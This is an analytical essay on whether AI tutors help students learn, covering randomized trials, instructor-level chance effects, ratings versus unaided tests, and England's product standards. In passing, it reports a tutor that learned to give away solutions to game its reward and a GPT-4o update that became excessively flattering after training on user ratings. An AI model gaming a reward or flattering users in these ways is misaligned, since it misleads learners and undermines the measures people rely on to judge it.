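The assistant's answers are a poor explanation for why grades fell, since 85% of the students never saw one. *Interact More, Learn More?* reports a randomized trial of a similar AI tutor, which also drew on course materials, in an introductory marketing course. Students with the tutor did no better or worse than those with ordinary teaching, and those who used it more did no better than those who used it less.

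Withholding answers does not guarantee a gain either. Khanmigo withheld them, but the gain in Tennessee was about what the exercises alone would have produced. The trials of instructors' tools included many kinds of tools at once, so the gains may not have come from the coaching and practice tools.

#### What the tools displaced

An AI tool can reduce learning if it replaces something better. In Tennessee, it replaced other remedial practice and students spent the same time in class, so they had little to lose. At Maryland, the fall in recorded participation suggests that students did less of their ordinary coursework. Those who used the assistant, again a small minority, were also more likely than their classmates to say they asked the instructor fewer questions.

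If the assistant led students to use other chatbots for their coursework, the damage could have extended to students who never opened it. Homework scores should then have risen, as they did in the Chinese county where students used AI for homework. The Maryland team found that they stayed the same or fell. This is a reason to doubt the explanation, although students may have handed in less work, or AI may not have helped much with those assignments.

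Recorded participation also depends on what the instructor asks students to do online. If one instructor sets a weekly quiz on the course website and another gives the same quizzes on paper, the first instructor's students will have far more recorded activity, even if both classes work equally hard. With 15 instructors in each group, a few such differences could produce a large gap between the groups.

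More engagement doesn't always mean more learning. UMass Amherst describes a study of 57 students in two sections of an economics course. The section that used AI with structured guidance was more engaged and more confident, but did no better on exams. At the 19 universities, exam scores rose without any detectable change in engagement, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise or fall in engagement.

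#### Grades and exams

The fall in participation may account for part of the fall in grades. Suppose participation counts for 10% of the grade and participation scores have an SD of 20 points. A fall of 0.9 SD in participation is then 18 points, which lowers the final grade by 1.8 points. If final grades have an SD of 8 points, that is a fall of 0.23 SD, over half of the loss in Maryland's matched sections. Grades would fall by this much even if students did just as well on an exam. The real courses may have weighted participation quite differently.

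Elsewhere, AI seems to have raised grades, which makes the fall at Maryland more surprising. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, examined AI's effect on university grades. According to The Decoder's *AI is inflating student grades and the effect points to outsourced work*, the data covered 319 courses from 2018 to 2025, and the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points. The rise came from homework rather than exams.

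The trial at the 19 universities is better evidence about learning than Maryland's because it used exams. But the use of exams doesn't explain why one trial found a positive effect and the other a negative one.

#### Thirty instructors

The Maryland trial had 2,379 students, but the researchers randomly assigned only 30 instructors. If some of them grade more strictly than others, the two groups can easily end up with different average grades when the tool does nothing. Suppose that instructors' average grades differ with an SD of 0.4 on the scale of student grades. The typical gap between two random groups of 15 is then

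0.4 × √(1/15 + 1/15) = 0.15 SD.

About one such trial in 20 would show a gap of 0.29 SD or more in either direction by chance. If the researchers could have assigned the 2,379 students individually, with the same grading for everyone, the typical chance gap would have been 0.04 SD. Comparing sections of the same course removes differences between courses, but not between instructors, and it leaves fewer instructors to compare.

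Statistical tests can allow for this, but they are less reliable with few groups. Oreopoulos and Low warn that standard methods may understate the uncertainty even with their 53 grades. The trial at the 19 universities also had few classes, but it compared each instructor's classes with that instructor's earlier ones, which removed the effect of some instructors always grading more strictly or setting harder exams.

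Much of the Maryland result is most likely due to chance differences between instructors, which could affect students whether or not they used the assistant. Few students used it, and recorded participation fell by more than those few could have caused. The assistant may still have done some harm, particularly if it changed students' attitudes to AI in general.

The trials may also disagree less than their averages suggest. The interval for the full Maryland sample includes zero, and the interval for the 19 universities starts at 0.06 SD, which is also the estimate for Tennessee. A repeat of the Maryland trial would need many more instructors, because adding students to the same 30 instructors' classes would hardly reduce the uncertainty.

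## What students like and what they learn

A company that runs an AI tutor can see within minutes whether a student rated a reply highly, and within a day whether she came back. To find out whether she learned anything, it would have to give her an unaided test a week later, which few companies do routinely. Students often can't tell how much they are learning, so their ratings and return visits are unreliable substitutes for that test.

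### Why easy practice feels like learning

A *judgement of learning* is a person's estimate of how well she will remember something. She can't inspect her memory directly, so she relies on clues such as how smoothly a text reads or how quickly an answer comes to mind. These clues mostly reflect how accessible the material is at that moment.

Suppose the algebra student reads a full solution to 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. Every line makes sense, and a minute later she can still recite the rule about the bracket, so she feels she knows it. But next week she will have to produce the steps herself, which is harder than following them. If she spends the same time working on the tutor's question and gets two wrong answers, she may feel she is learning nothing. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?*, argue that chatbots may strengthen the illusion of understanding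 because they give quick, fluent and simplified answers. They did not test this in an experiment, but older experiments support the psychology behind it.

In 2008 Nate Kornell and Robert Bjork showed people six paintings by each of 12 artists. They showed half of the artists one at a time and mixed the other artists' paintings together. The participants then tried to identify who had painted pictures they hadn't seen before. They were right about 60% of the time for the artists they had studied in mixed order and about 35% of the time for the others. Yet most of them said after the test that seeing an artist's paintings together had helped them at least as much as mixing them. Seeing similar paintings in a row makes a style easy to notice, which feels like learning it, while mixing them makes people notice how artists differ.

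In 2019, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues found the same mismatch in a real course. They randomly assigned introductory physics students at Harvard to a polished lecture or an active class, where students worked on problems in small groups before the instructor explained them. Both groups covered the same material, and they swapped formats for a second lesson. Students scored about half a standard deviation higher on a test after the active class, but rated their learning about half a standard deviation lower. Favero and colleagues summarize the result as students mistaking mental effort for failure and a smooth lecture for effective teaching.

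The test came straight after the lesson, so the experiment doesn't show how much students remembered later. Some students may also have disliked the active class because it was unfamiliar. But the experiment does show that a course survey can rank two ways of teaching in the wrong order. Similarly, students in the Turkish trial who had used the answering chatbot did worse on the exam but didn't think they had learned less.

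In 1991 Thomas Nelson and John Dunlosky had people study word pairs and predict whether they would remember the second word. They predicted far more accurately after a delay, when they saw only the first word, than immediately after studying the pair. A tutor could show the algebra student a new equation the next day and, before offering any help, ask how sure she is that she can solve it. Her answer would be a better guide to whether she can than a rating she gave with the solution in front of her.

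### What students ask for

When researchers ask students what they want from a tutor, few choose the answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, surveyed 330 students in grades 7 to 11 at three Chinese public schools about getting stuck on a mathematics problem:

| Preferred help | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Some hints, to continue thinking | 65.6% |
| More time to think | 17.5% |
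| A question about what they don't understand | 13.9% |
| The correct answer | 3.0% |

In response to an open question, 54.9% of students wrote that an AI tutor should never give the answer directly. But teachers had passed on the survey invitations, so students may have given the answer they thought a good student should give, even though the survey was anonymous. The question was also hypothetical, and students with homework due the next morning might answer differently.

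Logs record what students ask for when they have a real problem to solve. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues (2026) examined 142,526 messages that 309 students sent to an AI tutor during a university cybersecurity course. Only 3.5% of the messages were direct requests for a solution. This figure isn't directly comparable with the survey's 3.0%, which is a share of students rather than messages. Each student sent about 461 messages on average, so 3.5% is about 16 requests for a solution per student over the course.

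These requests were more common when students were lost. Tompkins and colleagues sorted the conversations by style. "Proactive" conversations tended to begin with a focused question, and 11.8% of them included a request for the solution. "Reactive" ones tended to begin with a confused student, who then kept sending code and error messages, and 25.8% of them included such a request. A student may sincerely prefer hints but still ask for the answer when the hints stop helping.

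Students probably wanted answers more than the logs suggest. The tutor had instructions to guide students with questions and no access to the solutions, so asking it for a solution seldom worked. Half of the students whose programming assistant had a "See Solution" control used it at least once. Students at Maryland rarely asked for feedback on their own work.

In all nine parts of the cybersecurity course, students solved the exercise at least as often in proactive conversations, where they asked focused questions, as in reactive ones. The gap reached 14.3 percentage points in the most advanced part. These results measure performance rather than learning, because the tutor was available throughout. The students who asked focused questions may also have been stronger to begin with.

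#### Liking a tutor that holds back

Students can appreciate a tutor that withholds answers. In interviews for *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), eight computer science students said they appreciated solving problems on their own with an AI tutor, though four found its feedback repetitive, vague or hard to interpret. *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026) reports that programming students slightly preferred a guided course tutor to general chatbots for learning and exam preparation. In *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor* (2025), learners rated another guided course tutor as useful, but some called its replies too generic or overly cautious, although its designers had made it cautious to encourage reflection.

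Such complaints are hard to interpret because a student who calls a hint unhelpful may be reacting to effort that will help her later, or the hint may be bad. Human tutors in the LearnLM trial saw students lose interest because the model kept asking questions, which was a teaching fault rather than a desirable difficulty. A designer who dismisses every complaint as laziness won't fix faults like this.

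### How satisfaction shapes a product

Satisfaction influences a tutor in several ways. Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and designers can compare two versions by their ratings. Companies also count how many students return and how long they stay. Schools will look at those numbers when deciding whether to renew a licence, because a product with low use is hard to justify. Preference training also makes the model more likely to give the kinds of responses that raters prefer.

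*The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) compared students' ratings of AI feedback in a course with separate assessments of the feedback's quality. Measures of how students engaged with the feedback predicted high ratings fairly consistently, but most measures of teaching quality had weak or inconsistent links with ratings. A company that selected feedback by its ratings might therefore do little to improve the teaching.

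Training a model on users' ratings can also distort its behavior. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company later said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and believed this had helped weaken the signal that limited flattery. ChatGPT isn't designed mainly as a tutor, but if it praises a student's wrong method, she will probably like the reply and keep using the method.

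#### Satisfaction as a gate in training

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, used the satisfaction of a simulated student to decide what a tutor should learn from. They trained two versions of a small model, one to explain things directly and the other to teach by asking questions. Training worked like this:

1. The tutor sends a message to a student played by a second language model, which has hidden instructions to prefer that version's style.
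2. The student replies, for instance by complaining, "You're just telling me facts again."
3. AI judges decide whether the reply shows satisfaction.
4. If it does, the program makes no correction. If it doesn't, a copy of the original model uses the reply to work out what the tutor should have written, and the tutor shifts towards that.

The third step, which Shen and colleagues call a *feedback gate*, is stricter than a thumbs-up button. A student who only replies "okay" doesn't count as satisfied. She has to put something new into her own words, try to answer the tutor's question or add an idea, so the gate tests for some signs of thinking as well as pleasure.

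After training, another program chose between the two versions each time the student replied, based on the style the student seemed to prefer. Simulated students accepted 82.1% of the system's messages without objecting, compared with 75.6% for the untrained model. Students who liked explanations accepted 81.9% of messages from the explaining version but only 62.3% from the questioning one.

None of this measures whether a student would learn more from the style she likes. If the algebra student prefers explanations, the system will explain, even if a question would help her remember the rule. Shen and colleagues warn against treating simulated students' satisfaction as evidence that real people would learn. Their method is useful for matching preferences, but a school would need other evidence before using it to decide how to teach its students.

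### When the rating becomes the goal

A measure can track learning well at first and stop doing so once designers try to maximise it. In this invented example, a company changes its tutor three times and keeps each change because the average rating out of 5 goes up. The last column shows what it would find if it also tested students:

| Version | Average rating | Unaided test a week later |
|---|---|---|
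| Vague hints | 2.9 | 48% |
| Clear hints | 3.8 | 60% |
| Clear hints, or the answer on request | 4.2 | 55% |
| Answer at once | 4.5 | 47% |

The first change raises both the rating and the test score, because vague hints annoy students and teach them little. If the company compared the two at that point, it would conclude that ratings are a good guide to learning. But once the hints are clear, the easiest way to raise the rating further is to give students less to do, so the final version has the highest rating and the lowest test score.

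A measure becomes less reliable when people start using it as a target, a problem economists call *Goodhart's law*. Reinforcement learning can cause this much faster than a product team can, because the model tries thousands of variations and keeps whatever scores well. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tutor learned to give away solutions this way, and a reward based on ratings could push a tutor toward the same behavior.

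A real tutor doesn't necessarily follow this pattern. Immediate explanations beat hints in the trial by Cao and colleagues, and at the 19 universities, exam scores rose while far more students welcomed the AI tools than objected to them. Satisfaction and learning can rise together, but a company that has only ratings can't tell whether its tutor fits the second row of the table or the fourth.

### An unused tutor teaches nothing

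Satisfaction is also worth taking seriously because students learn nothing from a tutor they don't use. In the two trials of a reading platform, many children seldom logged on. When they did, sessions lasted about 13 minutes in one trial and 26 in the other, according to Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, so short sessions were not the main problem. The researchers don't know whether the children found the platform dull or their teachers gave them other things to do.

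An invented example shows how much use can matter. A strict tutor raises scores by 0.02 SD for each hour of use, but students put up with it for only 5 hours a term. A lenient tutor teaches half as much per hour, and students use it for 15:

| Tutor | Effect per hour | Hours | Effect over the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.02 SD | 5 | 0.10 SD |
| Lenient | 0.01 SD | 15 | 0.15 SD |
| Lenient, but harmful | −0.01 SD | 15 | −0.15 SD |

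Students learn more in total from the lenient tutor, although they learn less from each hour with it. They would have to use the strict tutor for 7.5 hours to learn as much. But if the lenient tutor does so much of the students' work that each hour leaves them slightly worse off than their usual practice would, their extra use makes the total harm three times as large as it would be after 5 hours. More hours of use therefore help only if each hour is better for students than their usual practice.

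The extra hours also take time from other activities. Suppose the first two rows compare each tutor with doing nothing, but students would otherwise spend the time on exercises that raise scores by 0.008 SD an hour. The strict tutor then adds 5 × (0.02 − 0.008) = 0.06 SD, and the lenient one adds 15 × (0.01 − 0.008) = 0.03 SD. The strict tutor is now better, because the lenient one mostly replaces practice that is nearly as effective. A small effect per hour may be enough to make a tutor worthwhile if students use it on the bus, when they would not otherwise study, but a tutor that replaces homework needs a larger effect.

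### Getting students to accept the effort

Designers can try to make students more willing to do the work a demanding tutor requires, rather than settle for an easy tutor that teaches little.

A tutor can explain why the work is hard. Deslauriers and colleagues gave students a short talk early in the semester about the benefits of active classes and the false impression that effort can create. At the end of the semester, about two-thirds said their opinion of active learning had improved. This change in attitude may keep students from giving up, but it doesn't show that the talk helped them learn. Kornell and Bjork's participants kept their mistaken belief even after taking a test, so one explanation may not be enough. A tutor could repeat the lesson using the student's own results, for example by showing her that she solved more of the equations she practised over several days than of those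 she practised in one evening.

A mastery rule gives students a more immediate reason to use help well, because copying one answer won't get them past the next question. The NUMI trial only weakly supports this, since the rule alone did not improve later test scores and the AI tutor added little, if anything. After several failures, the program should also teach the student the method or call the teacher, to prevent wheel-spinning.

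#### Help that opens by itself

Students who don't ask for help may accept it if it arrives at the right moment. In Li and colleagues' survey, 52.4% wanted the tutor to offer a small hint when it noticed they were stuck, then add more if necessary. Another 24.2% wanted help only on request. About three-quarters would let the tutor track their steps and common mistakes, but only 55.2% would share how long they had been stuck, and 34.8% whether they were paying attention. A tutor that steps in after a second wrong line of algebra uses only information that most students are willing to share.

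Khan Academy redesigned its website in 2026 to address this problem. Sal Khan had told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo was a "non-event" for most students. The redesign builds the AI more closely into the exercises instead of just placing it beside them. "We had to make productive struggle harder to sidestep," Khan wrote. He hopes this will lead to larger learning gains, but the Tennessee results predate the redesign.

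There is some reason to doubt this, because students did not write to Khanmigo noticeably more often once its chat opened by default. Students can easily ignore a chat window that opens by itself, but not a question inside the exercise. NUMI's tutor, which stepped in after a student's first mistake, was harder to ignore, but it slowed students down. A redesign could therefore lead to more conversations but leave students less time to practise.

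#### Teachers and defaults

A teacher can require effort that a company would hesitate to demand of its customers. She can set the problems, as teachers did on Goblins, decide when students can see the answers, and notice who has stopped trying. Philip Oreopoulos, who led the Tennessee trials, told Chalkbeat that a keen student can already use the technology as a good tutor, but that most students don't.

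Teachers' control is also limited, because a student who finds the school's tutor too strict can open an ordinary chatbot at home. Strict settings on the tutor work best when some practice takes place in class, or when an unaided test gives students a reason to do the work themselves.

### What England's product standards require

The UK government has turned part of this debate into official guidance. The Department for Education first published safety standards for AI products in English schools and colleges as *Generative AI* (2025). On 19 January 2026 it added standards on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. According to Connected by Data's *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (2026), the new cognitive standards capture the idea of a "schools mode" that pupils had raised in an earlier project. The education secretary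 said these standards would prevent AI from acting as a substitute for cognitive development (*Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*).

The version of 19 January expects products for learners not to give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default. A product should instead:

- start with hints or partial steps and add detail gradually
- ask for the learner's input first, such as a first step or an account of what she understands
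- show a full solution only after a genuine attempt
- make it harder to switch to a mode that gives solutions more readily, or require a teacher's approval
- record when learners hand their thinking over to the system, and report it to teachers

Signs that students are handing over their thinking include clicking to reveal a solution, pasting text into an answer box and choosing an option such as "complete this for me". The department allows exceptions only in specific cases, such as reviewing prior knowledge.

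*Generative AI* also limits how far a company may pursue satisfaction. It says products should not flatter learners or prolong use to increase engagement or revenue. They should have default time limits that learners can't bypass, and should avoid persistent questioning unless it has a clear teaching purpose.

Much of this matches the research. Requiring an attempt first, then giving more help after each failure, resembles the contingent tutoring that Wood and Wood built into QUADRATIC. The rule on worked examples is harder to defend. The standards count opening one as a sign that the learner is avoiding thought, but beginners often learn well from them. If a student has never seen a bracket expanded, a good tutor might begin with an example, but the default forbids this unless an exception applies. The department describes the list as a minimum that it may change as evidence develops.

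These standards are guidance for suppliers and schools, but they may become more binding. In early November 2026, Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026) reported that an education minister was worried about companies using game-like features to increase screen time. A week later, the department opened a consultation on a certification scheme it would run. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that certification would focus on whether products meet safety requirements, and that ministers may make participation a legal requirement if too few companies join. According to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026), the proposals cover AI tutors and would require companies to design products to minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children.

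### Deciding releases by an unaided test

Under the English standards, developers should publish a plan with outcome measures for children's development, but the standards don't specify an unaided test. A tutor could follow every rule about hints and attempts without teaching anything. To find out whether students learn more from a new version of its tutor, a company could randomly assign them to the new or old version, then test them all without AI a week or more later.

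The effect of offering the tutor in such a trial reflects both how much students use it and how much they learn from it, so nobody would have to decide separately how much satisfaction is worth. In the example above, the strict tutor would score 0.10 SD and the lenient one 0.15, or −0.15 if it was harmful. The test has to take place in class or somewhere else where nearly everyone takes it, because students who gave up on the tutor are the most likely to skip an optional test.

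Such a trial needs many students. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, each version needs roughly 16 divided by the square of the effect. For an effect of 0.1 SD, that is

16 / 0.1² = 1,600 students per version.

A trial needs about 6,400 students in each group to detect a difference of 0.05 SD in test scores. A pretest that explains half of the variation in scores would halve that number, while assigning whole classes instead of individual students would raise it. Large platforms have enough students to run such trials regularly, but a small company might have to share a trial with others or test only its most important changes.

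The company should decide beforehand how large a loss it would accept, and release a new version only if the data rule out a larger one. Finding no significant difference would not be enough. With 1,600 students in each group and no pretest, the margin of error is about 0.07 SD either way, so there could be a loss of that size even if the measured difference were zero. The company could still use ratings every day to find confusing hints and slow pages, but a higher rating alone should not justify giving students more of the answer.
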